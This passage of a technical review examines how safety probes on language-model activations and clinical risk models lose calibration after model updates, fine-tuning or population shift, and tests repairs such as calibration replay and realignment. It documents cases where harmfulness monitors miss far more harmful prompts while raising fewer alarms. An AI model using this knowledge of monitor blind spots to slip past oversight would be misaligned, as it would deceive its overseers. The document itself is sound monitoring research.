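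| Update, second phase | New false-positive rate ÷ old | Harmful prompts flagged | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 74% → 37% | −0.004 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2.3 | 77% → 84% | −0.001 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.0 | 74% → 70% | −0.004 |
| Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini | 1.2 | 73% → 74% | −0.001 |
| OLMo-2-7B, base to supervised fine-tuning | 5.9 | 71% → 90% | +0.003 |
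| OLMo-2-7B, supervised to preference training | 1.1 | 83% → 84% | 0.000 |
| OLMo-2-7B, preference training to final model | 1.1 | 83% → 84% | 0.000 |
| Tulu-3-8B, supervised to preference training | 0.8 | 83% → 78% | −0.001 |
| Tulu-3-8B, preference training to final model | 0.9 | 83% → 81% | 0.000 |

Here the false-positive rate at least doubled in two of nine cases. In the Mistral update it fell to about a twentieth of its old value, while the share of harmful prompts that got through rose from 26% to 63%. A certificate that limited only the false-positive rate would still have held after this update, although the filter caught only half as many harmful prompts as before. An operator who watched the number of alarms might have mistaken the change for an improvement.

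Some of the smaller increases may reflect sampling error, which alone can put a 1% threshold set on 1,000 prompts well off target. Shire and Kim tested whether the frozen threshold missed its target by clearly more than it already did on the old model. With the 1% target, it did so for only two of the seven first-phase updates on Aegis 2.0, Mistral and Gemma-2. With a 5% target, where sampling error is relatively smaller, it did so for six. An operator of one of the other Llama probes would therefore have seen more false alarms after the update, but possibly no more than an unlucky calibration sample could have caused.

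A stable false-positive rate on one population doesn't guarantee a stable rate on another. After the update from Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, the probe's false-positive rate rose by a factor of only 1.2 on WildGuardMix, but by a factor of 2.2 on the safe prompts in XSTest. After the first Mistral update, a probe at a slightly deeper layer flagged 48% of XSTest's safe prompts, up from 5%.

The problem isn't specific to linear probes. When Shire and Kim replaced the logistic regression with a small neural network, the false-positive rate still at least doubled in seven of the nine first-phase cases.

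### The two-moment model

Shire and Kim found that two numbers explain most of the change in the false-positive rate, namely the mean and the standard deviation of the scores of harmless prompts. Their two-moment model takes each harmless prompt's old score and moves it to

new score = μ₁ + (old score − μ₀) × σ₁/σ₀

where μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and standard deviation before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ are those after it. The predicted false-positive rate is the share of these new scores at or above the old threshold. The model keeps the order of the prompts and the shape of their distribution, and changes only its position and width.

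If scores on harmless prompts are normally distributed, a threshold that flags 1% of those prompts is 2.33 standard deviations above the mean score. If an update raises every score by one standard deviation, the threshold is 1.33 standard deviations above the new mean and flags 9.2% of harmless prompts. If the mean stays the same but the standard deviation grows by 20%, the threshold is 2.33/1.2, or 1.94, new standard deviations above the mean and flags 2.6%. With both changes, it flags 13%.

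A modest shift in the opposite direction is enough to cause the kind of failure seen in the second Mistral update. Lowering every score by one standard deviation puts the threshold 3.33 standard deviations above the mean and cuts the rate from 1% to 0.04%.

The normal curve also explains why the false-alarm rate changes by a smaller factor when the threshold is looser. A threshold for a 5% rate is 1.64 standard deviations above the mean, and a shift of one standard deviation raises the rate to 26%, about five times the target, compared with nine times for a 1% target. In the experiments, the rate at least doubled in five of the 18 cases with a 5% target, compared with ten with a 1% target. A 5% target can still produce more extra false alarms because the starting rate is higher.

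The same arithmetic roughly reproduces the worst case in the first phase. Suppose harmless and harmful prompts both have normally distributed scores with the same spread. The probe's AUROC before the update, 0.917, then means the two average scores are about 1.96 standard deviations apart. A threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate would catch 36% of harmful prompts. Raising all the scores by 1.3 standard deviations would increase the false-positive rate to 15% and detection to 82%, without changing the AUROC. Shire and Kim measured detection rates of 40% before the update and 79% after it.

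In the second phase, they recorded their predictions in their own repository and then tested the two-moment model on 63 combinations of update and layer. The model came within a factor of 1.5 of the measured change in 57 of them (90%). Many of the 63 were easy to predict, because the rate changed by less than a factor of 1.5 in 41 of them (65%). A model that always predicted no change would have been right in those cases.

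The 22 combinations in which the rate moved are a harder test. The two-moment model was within a factor of 1.5 in 17 of them (77%), and a version that allowed only for the shift in the mean was that close in nine. In the first phase, where more rates moved, the two-moment model was within this range in 103 of 120 such combinations and the mean-only version in 32. The change in spread therefore matters as much as the shift in the mean.

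The model can explain the effect of an update but can't forecast it, because it takes μ₁ and σ₁ from the updated model's scores on the same prompts whose false-positive rate it then calculates. It does suggest that a check based on stored harmless prompts could detect most such failures without new labels.

### Why the two phases are not comparable

Eight of nine thresholds failed in the first phase and three of nine in the second. Shire and Kim warn against concluding from this that the step from a base model to an instruction-tuned one causes most of the failures, because several other things differed between the phases.

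| | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | Base model | Instruction-tuned, with one exception |
| Format of the prompt | Plain text | The model's own chat format, except for the base model |
| Tokens that the probe averages | All | Only those of the user's message |
| Prompts | Mostly Aegis 2.0 | WildGuardMix |
| Calibration prompts | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Choice of updates | No written rule | A rule fixed before any test scores existed |

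The prompt format may matter a great deal. In the first phase, the instruction-tuned models received prompts without the formatting their developers intended, so the unusual input may have caused part of the shift in their states. In the second phase, the format changed together with the weights in three updates, including both of the updates in which the false-positive rate doubled.

The direction of the failure can also depend on details of the probe's design. In an additional analysis of the second phase, the probe read only the last position of the formatted prompt instead of an average over the user's message. The ratio fell from 5.9 to 0.53 for OLMo-2's first training step and from 2.3 to 0.50 for the Llama update. The Qwen update, which had barely changed the rate before, now cut it to 0.24 of its old value. No threshold in the second phase had a doubled rate any more, but three had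 a rate below half. This analysis also used newly selected layers and settings, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the reading position.

Results from two other models, OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-8B, make this conclusion more plausible. Shire and Kim describe a concurrent anonymous submission that applied the same probes across successive training stages of these models. Thresholds again drifted while rankings were preserved, and updates to an instruction-tuned model moved the threshold less than updates to a base model.

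### Losses of AUROC after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning by a model's user can do more damage to ranking than the public releases did. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, both instruction-tuned, then fine-tuned or compressed the models and ran the old probes again. The probes had four tasks:

- recognising harmful prompts
- recognising high-stakes situations, in synthetic prompts made from templates
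- recognising personal information
- telling unsafe prompts in XSTest from safe ones that resemble them

For each task, Duan trained five probes at each of six layers. Twelve kinds of update would have given 2,880 combinations, but some compressed versions of Gemma did not exist, which left 2,520. In the table, a large drop is a fall in AUROC of at least 0.05.

| Update | Combinations | Median change in AUROC | Large drops | AUROC below 0.70 afterwards |
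|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit or 4-bit quantization | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights only, other methods | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights and internal states | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA merged into the weights | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| LoRA on a 4-bit model (QLoRA) | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

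Quantization hardly affected the ranking, but that doesn't make an old threshold safe.

Results differed as much between tasks as between updates. The next table combines all the updates, including quantization. Its last column compares the probe before and after the update, both at a 1% false-positive rate, which assumes the operator has moved the threshold to keep that rate.

| Task | Median AUROC before | Median change in AUROC | Large drops | Change in detection at 1% false positives |
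|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57.1% | −6.7 points |
| Harmful prompts | 0.946 | −0.024 | 35.9% | −10.0 points |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21.0% | −11.7 points |
| Unsafe prompts in XSTest | 0.993 | −0.005 | 7.9% | −3.3 points |

The last column is imprecise. Each test set had at most about 150 negative examples, so a 1% false-positive rate allows only one false alarm, and a single high-scoring negative can change the detection rate considerably.

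The evidence is also narrower than it looks from the number of combinations, because the 1,680 fine-tuning results come from four training runs on each of two models. The first two LoRA rows describe the same updates, since merging an adapter into the weights leaves the model's function unchanged apart from rounding. Probes at neighbouring layers also tend to fail together. Duan's standard confidence intervals treat all the combinations as independent, so they are too narrow. As a partial check, Duan trained the safety adapter with three random seeds, and the median change in AUROC varied by at most 0.024.

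Duan concludes that adapting a quantized model with QLoRA is especially damaging, but a more damaging training set could account for some or all of the difference. The only QLoRA adapter was trained for safety, while the LoRA rows average over adapters for general instructions, safety and privacy.

The effect on the probes depended on the fine-tuning data. The harmfulness probes deteriorated mainly after safety fine-tuning, and lost only 0.017 of AUROC with an adapter trained to remove personal information. However, retraining a behaviour did not always damage the corresponding probe. The XSTest probes stayed comparatively stable even after safety fine-tuning.

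Most of the lost information was still in the updated models. In 42 combinations, Duan trained a new probe on the updated states and recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. The updates had therefore moved the signal away from the direction the old probe uses.

Duan also recorded the probes' ECE and used it to predict which ones would fail, but the paper doesn't report the ECE values, so it doesn't show how much the probes' calibration changed.

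### Random noise, targeted fine-tuning and releases

AUROC fell to chance in the simulation, often fell by several points in Duan's experiment, and barely changed in the tests on public releases. These results can all be right because the updates changed the scores in different ways. The table shows four possible changes to a hypothetical probe with normally distributed scores, an AUROC of 0.85 and a threshold set for 1% false positives.

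| Change to the scores | AUROC | False-positive rate | Harmful prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 1% | 19% |
| All scores rise by one standard deviation | 0.85 | 9% | 56% |
| All scores fall by one standard deviation | 0.85 | 0.04% | 3% |
| Each score changes at random, with a standard deviation of one | 0.77 | 5% | 27% |
| The two classes end up half as far apart | 0.70 | 1% | 6% |

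The public releases mostly resemble the second and third rows, with some change in spread. Gaussian noise in the embeddings corresponds to the fourth row, but the noise would have to be far stronger than in the table to lower AUROC to 0.50. When fine-tuning moves the signal away from the direction a probe uses, the classes move closer together, as in the last row. Checking the false-positive rate would not reveal this problem, even though the probe now misses 94% of harmful prompts instead of 81%.

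The choice of probe may also account for part of the difference. Shire and Kim's main results use the layer that performed best on the old model, while Duan counted all six layers. Across all the layers Shire and Kim evaluated in the first phase, the largest fall in AUROC was 0.106, or 0.157 with the software's default setting, which constrains the probe's weights less. Duan's probes also used only the last token, while Shire and Kim's averaged over many tokens.

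These choices can't explain everything. Shire and Kim also made nine LoRA fine-tunes of Mistral-7B, and the median change in AUROC at the selected layer was only about −0.009. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, found larger losses. According to Shire and Kim, ordinary probes in that work lost an average of 5.1 to 9.7 AUROC points after fine-tuning of Qwen2.5 models on 256 or 512 examples about refusing requests. The prompts came from XSTest, on which Duan's probes were the most stable. The models, training data and amount of training all varied between these experiments, and nobody has yet changed them one at a time.

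The Mistral fine-tunes separate the effect of the training data from that of the model. Shire and Kim trained the same base model for the same number of steps on either Alpaca's everyday instructions or PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of answers rated for safety. After 25 steps, the false-positive rate at the worst layer was 1.6 times the target with Alpaca and 21 times with PKU-SafeRLHF. After 100 steps, the rates were lower, at 1.4 and 10 times the target. Each figure comes from a single training run.

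Training on the safety data seems to have pushed harmless prompts towards the side that the probe classifies as harmful. After 25 steps, the average state of these prompts had moved by 51 units, where one unit is the standard deviation of a coordinate. This movement was almost perpendicular to the probe's direction, at about 88 degrees, but it was large enough to shift the prompts about 2 units along that direction. The Alpaca fine-tune moved the average state by 29 units, with almost no movement along the probe's direction.

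None of these experiments with real updates reports how much the probes' probabilities changed, so the simulation's two sets of ECE figures can't be compared with any from a released model. A shift in the scores would normally damage the probabilities too. For example, if an update adds 1 to every logit, it multiplies the odds by 2.7, and a correct probability of 10% becomes 23%. Shire and Kim cite an anonymous submission that studied probes that predict the errors of a model for images and text. It found that further training of the model mostly shifted the probes' scores by a common amount, so the rankings stayed the same while the probabilities drifted.

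## Observations of risk models in clinical use

Hospitals have used risk models for more than twenty years, often without altering them, so their records can show how calibration changes when the weights stay fixed and the patients change. The fine-tuning experiments mostly changed the weights and tested on the same kind of data. Most of the clinical studies measured calibration without any certificate, but one from 2026 tested a conformal threshold on patients from a second hospital.

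### Long-run studies of calibration drift

Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, built seven models, including logistic regression, a random forest and a neural network, to predict which hospital patients would have a sudden loss of kidney function. They fitted the models to 2003 admissions at US Veterans Affairs hospitals, then tested them unchanged on the next nine years of admissions.

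The seven models' AUROC stayed around 0.75, but all of them overestimated patients' risk of kidney injury. The overestimate grew over the years in the regression models and stayed small in the random forest and the neural network. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) note in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* that the share of patients with a kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2% over the same period. A model that kept predicting 7.7% on average would, by the end, have predicted 24% too many injuries.

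A second study, *Calibration Drift Among Regression and Machine Learning Models for Hospital Mortality* (Davis, Lasko and colleagues, 2018), tracked models that predict death within 30 days of admission. It covered seven years, starting from 2006 admissions. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* (Davis, 2017), a thesis on both groups of patients, reports that the models' ranking of patients by risk held up but calibration declined with every method. In the mortality data, a logistic regression with an L2 penalty, which keeps the coefficients small, drifted about as little as the random forest, so regression models are not always the worst at staying calibrated.

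A change in case mix, the proportions of different kinds of patient, affects the calibration of some models more than others. Suppose two equally common groups have risks of 4% and 10%, and a model predicts a 7% risk for everyone. Its average prediction is correct at first, but if the second group grows to 80% of patients, the average risk rises to 8.8% and the model's predictions are too low on average. A model that predicted 4% for the first group and 10% for the second would still be calibrated.

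The heart-surgery model EuroSCORE drifted much further. Van Calster and colleagues summarise its predictions of in-hospital death for 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. Observed mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%, while the average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%. The model predicted 1.4 deaths for every actual death at the start and 2.7 by the end. Its AUROC varied between 0.79 and 0.85 without a steady decline.

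All these figures describe hospital care before 2014, so they are a poor guide to how fast a current model will drift. They do show that a frozen threshold can stop working even if the weights don't change. Shire and Kim ran the same prompts through language models before and after updates, and found that rankings stayed steady while error rates shifted. An operator who saw this pattern without running the same inputs through both versions couldn't tell whether the model or the population had changed.

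### Four systems after deployment

*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four systems in daily use at one healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. Their models, inputs and thresholds did not change during that time. The table compares their results at validation, in the first six months of use, and afterwards. The calibration slope relates the observed log odds of an event to the predicted log odds. It should be 1, and a lower value means the predictions are too extreme.

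| System | AUROC | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|
| A: deterioration of hospital patients | 0.82 → 0.81 → 0.78 | 1.01 → 0.88 → 0.71 |
| B: sepsis | 0.80 → 0.79 → 0.75 | 0.99 → 0.86 → 0.69 |
| C: diagnosis in specialist clinics | 0.84 → 0.83 → 0.82 | 1.02 → 0.93 → 0.85 |
| D: adverse outcomes, from scans | 0.86 → 0.83 → 0.79 | 1.03 → 0.95 → 0.89 |

System A also ended with a calibration intercept of −0.36, where zero is ideal. If the slope and intercept come from a single fitted line, a predicted risk of 80% meant an actual risk of about 65%, and a predicted 5% meant about 8%. These errors go in opposite directions, so an average over all patients could hide much of the miscalibration.

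Kopanitsa concludes that calibration usually fails before ranking does. Systems A and B clearly support this, since their calibration slopes had fallen well below 1 within six months while AUROC had barely moved. But System D had the largest fall in AUROC of the four systems and the smallest fall in slope, so an operator who checked only calibration would have missed the larger problem.

Calibration declined most when inputs such as recent vital signs or laboratory results were missing or late. The decline had almost no association with changes in patients' age and other demographics. This suggests that a model's scores can shift because of how staff record data, even if the patients stay the same. But missing data and miscalibration both increased over time, so a third factor could have caused both. The confidence intervals are also surprisingly narrow for 18 to 24 monthly values per system.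 Kopanitsa is the only author and the systems are anonymous, so outsiders can't easily check these results.

Drift doesn't always affect decisions. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024) found stable AUROCs over several years and some calibration shift in models for delirium and sepsis. The shift did not reduce the models' clinical usefulness, measured by weighing the cases they caught against their false alarms.

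### Conformal coverage on a second hospital dataset

Eniolade (2026), in *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, trained five classifiers to recognise chronic kidney disease and set conformal thresholds for 90% coverage. The data came from 400 patients at a hospital in India, with 60 in the calibration set and 61 in the test set. Coverage ranged from 80% to 98% on the test set and from 21% to 25% on 97 patients from a hospital in Boston.

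The lowest original coverage, 0.80 for logistic regression, is weak evidence against the method because, with so few calibration and test patients, coverage has a standard deviation of about 5 points. The coverage theorem holds even for meaningless scores, which counts against Eniolade's explanation that the model's poorly calibrated probabilities caused the low coverage.

Chance can't explain the much larger drop in Boston. With 97 patients, a measured coverage of 22% is compatible with a true coverage between about 14% and 31%. Twenty-three of the patients had kidney disease, so a classifier that predicted disease for everyone would have a coverage of 23.7%, the same as the logistic regression's. If that classifier also gave everyone a disease probability of 1, its ECE would be 0.763. The measured ECEs were between 0.68 and 0.76. XGBoost, a classifier built from many decision trees, returned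 an empty set for 51 patients, which accounts for most of its misses.

The drop in the share of diseased patients from 62.5% to 23.7% can't be the main reason for the calibration failure, as Eniolade claims it is. All five classifiers had separated the original test patients perfectly, so a change in prevalence alone would have left their AUROC at 1.00. In Boston it was between 0.48 and 0.58. The change in prevalence would not have greatly reduced the coverage either. The random forest's prediction sets missed two of the 61 original test patients. Even if both were among the 23 healthy patients, reweighting to the Boston mix would give 93% coverage.

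A more likely explanation is the way the study matched the variables:

- Seven of the 24 inputs were absent from the Boston data, so Eniolade filled them with typical values from the Indian patients.
- The original data record blood urea, while the Boston data record blood urea nitrogen, a number about half as large for the same patient. The paper describes no conversion.
- Albumin in the original data is a urine test graded from 0 to 5. Blood albumin is normally around 4 grams per decilitre, so if the study used blood values for Boston, nearly every patient would have looked severely ill. The paper doesn't specify which test it used.
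- The original label is a hospital diagnosis. In Boston, a patient counted as diseased if an estimate of kidney function was below 60, which can also happen during a temporary kidney injury.

Kidney function was estimated from creatinine, age and sex, and creatinine was one of the classifiers' inputs. Ranking the Boston patients by creatinine alone should therefore have separated them well. An AUROC near 0.5 suggests that the other inputs outweighed creatinine, or that the matching was faulty.

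The Boston data are a demonstration set of 100 patients, released for testing software. Eniolade presents the experiment as a stress test, not a clinical validation. The experiment shows how completely a coverage guarantee can fail when the inputs no longer mean what they did at calibration. It doesn't measure how much coverage a working model would lose at a new hospital that recorded the same inputs in the same way.

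### The Epic Sepsis Model and its replacement

Hundreds of US hospitals have used a model from the software company Epic to predict sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the first version of the model on 38,455 hospitalisations from 2018 and 2019. The model was poorly calibrated, and its AUROC was 0.63, much lower than Epic had reported.

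This historical result doesn't demonstrate drift, although it is often cited as an example of a model failing in use. The study compared one hospital system's results with the developer's instead of following the model over time. The hospital system and the developer also defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on billing codes, which the researchers considered imprecise. Results at other hospitals varied. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) cites AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83 for the first version of the model.

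Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals fit to data from their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems. For each system, they found the threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | Threshold, on a scale of 0 to 100 | False-positive rate | AUROC |
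|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 17% | 0.82 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 12% | 0.85 |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 6% | 0.90 |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 4% | 0.92 |

A threshold from one system would give a different operating point in another, even though each had a locally fitted version of the model. At Michigan, a threshold of 37 would have caught fewer than 60% of cases.

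The second version ranked patients better than the first at every site. The first version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the sites. Besides fitting the second version locally, Epic had switched from logistic regression to a collection of decision trees and revised how it trained the model. Wong and colleagues had no copy of the second version without local fitting to test, so they couldn't say how much of the improvement came from the fitting.

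Of these clinical studies, this one comes closest to measuring the effect of changed weights, but it doesn't isolate that effect. The researchers chose a new threshold for each version, so the comparison also doesn't show what would have happened if they had kept the old one. To find out, a hospital would have to run both versions on the same patients, using the old threshold and the same definition of sepsis for both.

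### Possible causes of drift

Case mix changes when, for example, patients get older or a hospital begins to accept more difficult cases. Changes in medical practice alter the risk of otherwise similar patients, because better treatment prevents some of the events that the model predicts. Changes in coding affect only the records. If staff begin to record diabetes more thoroughly, a model that counts diabetes as a risk factor gives higher scores to the same people.

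A model can also affect its own calibration. Suppose it correctly predicts a 30% risk for each of 100 patients, and staff respond by treating all of them, which prevents a third of the events. Twenty patients have the event instead of 30, so the model seems to overestimate risk by 10 percentage points. Van Calster and colleagues point out that nobody can observe what would have happened to these patients without treatment.

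This feedback can also make a model look better than it is. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff had taken a culture and given antibiotics, and the patient's organs had begun to fail. An alert might prompt staff to order the culture and antibiotics, so the patient is counted, while a similar patient without an alert is not. In their study, the second version produced the alerts while the first ran silently, which may have favoured the second. The share of patients with sepsis did not change noticeably after the switch, so Wong and colleagues think the effect was limited.

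Different causes of miscalibration can leave identical records. Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 patients a 10% risk, and 80 have the event instead of the expected 100. The patients may have been healthier in some unrecorded way, their treatment may have improved, more thorough coding may have raised scores from 8% to 10%, or staff may have acted on the model's warnings. The corrections for covariate shift and label shift each assume a particular kind of change, so an operator can't choose between them from the event count alone.

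Davis and colleagues found that overprediction grew as the rate of kidney injury fell. This doesn't identify a cause, because a falling event rate with unchanged predictions is growing overprediction. The study does rule out the models' warnings as an explanation, because they built the models afterwards from old records, so the warnings could not have affected anyone's treatment.

The causes are hard to separate for EuroSCORE, even in principle. Improvements in anaesthesia and aftercare may have made surgeons more willing to operate on high-risk patients, in which case a change in practice also caused the change in case mix.

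An experiment could separate some of these causes. Reviewing a sample of old and new charts under one set of rules would reveal any change in coding, and hiding the predictions for randomly chosen patients would measure the model's effect on treatment. Hospitals may be reluctant to hide predictions. Wong and colleagues wanted to test both sepsis models silently but could not, because the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

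### Recalibrating and refitting

The Veterans Affairs hospitals recalibrate their mortality model every year. According to *Risk-Adjusting Mortality in the Nationwide Veterans Affairs Healthcare System*, this accounts for changes in diagnosis, coding, treatment and outcomes. The hospitals can correct the average prediction without knowing which of these changes caused the drift.

A single correction may not last. Suppose a hospital had multiplied every EuroSCORE prediction by 4.1/5.6 at the start of the study period, so that the average matched observed mortality. By the end, the corrected model would have predicted an average mortality of 5.6%, twice the observed 2.8%. Davis and colleagues recommend updating a model when its performance changes quickly, rather than only every one or two years.

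More complicated updates are not always better. *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department*, a protocol for updating a model of heart attack risk, describes a comparison by Siregar and colleagues of several ways to update EuroSCORE. Many of these methods, including re-estimating the coefficients and dynamic updating (which revises a model continually as new data arrive), gave similar improvements.

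Recalibration should do about as well as retraining when the risks of all patients have changed in the same way. If better care halves everyone's odds of dying, subtracting 0.69 from every predicted log odds corrects the probabilities completely. The steady AUROCs of the kidney-injury models and EuroSCORE suggest that recalibration could repair most of their error. Recalibration would not restore the lost ranking in Kopanitsa's System D, so the hospital would have to repair the missing inputs or retrain the model, although Kopanitsa didn't test either remedy.

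Both recalibration and retraining need recent patients with known outcomes. Van Calster and colleagues mention a rule of thumb that checking a model at a new site takes at least 100 to 200 cases in the rarer outcome category. At an injury rate of 6.2%, 100 cases means about 1,600 patients. Eniolade's Boston data had 23 cases. Recalibrating on the original data is no substitute for using recent patients. Fitting a rising step-shaped curve to the Indian validation patients cut the logistic regression's ECE from 0.345 to 0.022 on the original test set, but the corrected model had an ECE of 0.761 in Boston.

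Recalibration can also cause harm if the apparent error arose because the model's warnings led to treatment. In the earlier example, treatment cut the event rate from 30% to 20%, so recalibration would lower the predicted risk to 20%. If the hospital treats only patients with a predicted risk of at least 25%, the next 100 patients given the lower prediction would go untreated, and 30 of them would have the event.

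## Tests of ways to detect and repair a lapsed certificate

Developers who kept their labelled calibration examples can compute a new certificate after a model update without labelling more data, as long as the population is the same. If they kept none, or if the population has also changed, they have to use weaker checks or collect new outcomes.

### Calibration replay

Shihab and colleagues tested a repair of this kind, which they call calibration replay, in their fine-tuning experiments. It has four steps:

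1. For each task that the model learns, the developers set aside 200 labelled examples and never train on them.
2. After each round of fine-tuning, they run the stored examples of every task so far through the new model and compute the nonconformity scores again.
3. For 90% coverage, they take the 181st smallest of each task's 200 scores as that task's new threshold.
4. They use this threshold for new inputs from the same task.

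For eight tasks, the developers store 1,600 examples and score examples 7,200 times in total, because they score the first task's examples eight times and the last task's once. The method needs no extra training.

Rescoring the stored examples with the updated model makes the conformal proof apply again, because the calibration scores and the next score then come from the same model. That model was not trained on the stored examples, so they are exchangeable with new inputs from the same task. The proof holds for an update of any size, and the new guarantee lasts until the next update.

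The researchers compared calibration replay with other corrections on Llama-3 8B, after fine-tuning on their mixed sequence of tasks.

| Correction | Coverage loss, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None (old thresholds) | 33.1 |
| One new threshold from the latest task only | 12.8 |
| A new temperature for each task | 11.4 |
| One new threshold from all tasks pooled | 5.6 |
| Calibration replay, 200 examples per task | 1.8 |
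| New thresholds from 1,000 fresh examples per task | 1.1 |

Temperature scaling recovered about two thirds of the loss. One temperature per task can undo a uniform rise in confidence, like the doubled logits in the earlier example, but it can't undo an update that makes particular wrong answers more plausible.

The conformal guarantee for a pooled threshold holds only for the mixture of tasks. With eight equally common tasks, overall coverage would still be 90% if seven tasks had 100% coverage and the eighth had 20%. Shihab and colleagues prove that a task's coverage shortfall is at most the total variation distance between that task and the mixture. If the eight tasks share no inputs, this distance is 7/8, so the bound allows almost any shortfall.

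Separate thresholds avoid this problem if the operator knows which task each input belongs to. The task is easy to identify when a hospital uses one model for two kinds of scan, but harder when a chatbot gets legal and medical questions through the same text box. Each task also needs its own labelled examples, which the researchers acknowledge may not exist outside benchmarks.

More stored examples brought coverage closer to the target. The reported loss fell from 4.8 points with 50 examples per task to 2.9 with 100, 1.8 with 200, 0.9 with 500 and 0.6 with 1,000. The standard deviation of the coverage is 4.1 points with 50 examples, 2.1 with 200 and 0.9 with 1,000, which roughly fits the earlier suggestion that "loss" here means the distance from 90% in either direction.

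Shihab and colleagues attribute the fast improvement to smoothly distributed scores. But for continuous scores, the variation in coverage depends only on the number of examples and the target, not on the shape of the distribution. They also report slightly different losses for what amounts to the same procedure: 0.6 points for calibration replay with 1,000 examples, and 1.1 in the last row of the table. The ranking of the corrections is more reliable than the exact figures, and it agrees with the theorems.

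### New alarm thresholds from stored harmless prompts

A false-positive rate depends only on harmless inputs, so an operator can restore it without harmful examples. Shire and Kim tested this on the probes they had carried over to updated language models. They ran 1,000 stored harmless prompts through the new model and moved the threshold to the lowest score that flagged at most 1% of them. In the nine first-phase comparisons, the average false-positive rate on other prompts was 0.98 to 1.02 times the target. With 1,000 harmless prompts they had not used to set the old threshold, it was 0.96 to 1.02 times the target. Before the repair, the worst of these rates had been about 15 times the target.

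The repair does not measure how many harmful prompts the probe now catches. After the update from Mistral-7B to its instruction-tuned version, the share of harmful prompts caught with the new threshold fell from 40% to 35% in Aegis 2.0 and from 71% to 63% in WildGuardMix. In the other comparisons, detection with the new threshold stayed about the same or rose. Shire and Kim could measure this because they had labelled harmful prompts. An operator who stored only harmless prompts would see the same false-positive rate whether detection had improved or fallen sharply.

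The new threshold is not certified either, because the observed rate on the stored prompts has no margin for sampling error. The operator can get a certificate from the same scores with the stricter binomial method of Neyman-Pearson classification, but the probe then catches fewer harmful prompts. The certificate also requires the stored prompts to be independent draws from the population the probe now serves. Shire and Kim cite an anonymous submission in which a similar repair worked only when the harmless inputs came from the population on which the threshold had been validated.

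Some operators keep no labelled prompts but can record live traffic. For them, Shire and Kim tested quantile transfer, which sets the new threshold so that the probe flags the same share of traffic as before the update. When 1% of prompts were harmful both before and after the update, the false-positive rate was 0.98 to 1.09 times the target. When the harmful share rose to 5%, the false-positive rate fell to between 0.12 and 0.31 times the target, and on Aegis 2.0 the probe caught only 21% to 23% of harmful prompts.

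A probe that flags 1% of harmless prompts and 40% of harmful ones flags about 1.4% of all prompts when 1% are harmful. If the harmful share rises to 5%, the same threshold would flag about 3%. Quantile transfer raises the threshold until the probe flags 1.4% again, so the probe misses more harmful prompts as they become more common.

Re-estimating the probe's input scaling from live traffic was worse. The probe subtracts an average from each coordinate of the model's internal state, and that average originally came from equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. An average over mostly harmless traffic is much closer to a typical harmless prompt, so subtracting it moves harmless prompts towards the middle of the probe's scale, where more of them exceed the threshold. The false-positive rate was 5 to 24 times the target, compared with 1.0 to 1.7 times with equal numbers of harmful and harmless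 prompts.

### Realignment

A new threshold can't help a probe that no longer ranks inputs correctly. For such probes, Duan tested realignment, in which the developers run the same unlabelled prompts through the old and updated models. They then fit a matrix A that maps each internal state z of the updated model to the corresponding state of the old one. The unchanged probe takes Az as input instead of z.

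Duan tested realignment on 216 combinations of model, task, update, layer and random seed. In 105 the probe didn't need repair, and realignment repaired it in the other 111. A repair counted as successful if it recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or brought AUROC above 0.70. This criterion is lenient, since a probe that had fallen from 0.95 to 0.69 would pass at 0.71, but the typical results were much better. The personal-information probes, which had lost the most AUROC, recovered to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. Random rotations and mismatched pairs of states did not repair the probes, so the benefit came from the fitted correspondence between the two models.

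Shire and Kim then checked the false-positive rate after realignment. Duan doesn't specify how to fit A, so they tried two methods on 27 cases, nine from each phase and nine from their own fine-tunes. The rate was off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases with ridge regression, which allows any matrix but penalises large entries, and in 13 with a pure rotation. Ranking stayed good throughout, but these probes had ranked well before realignment too.

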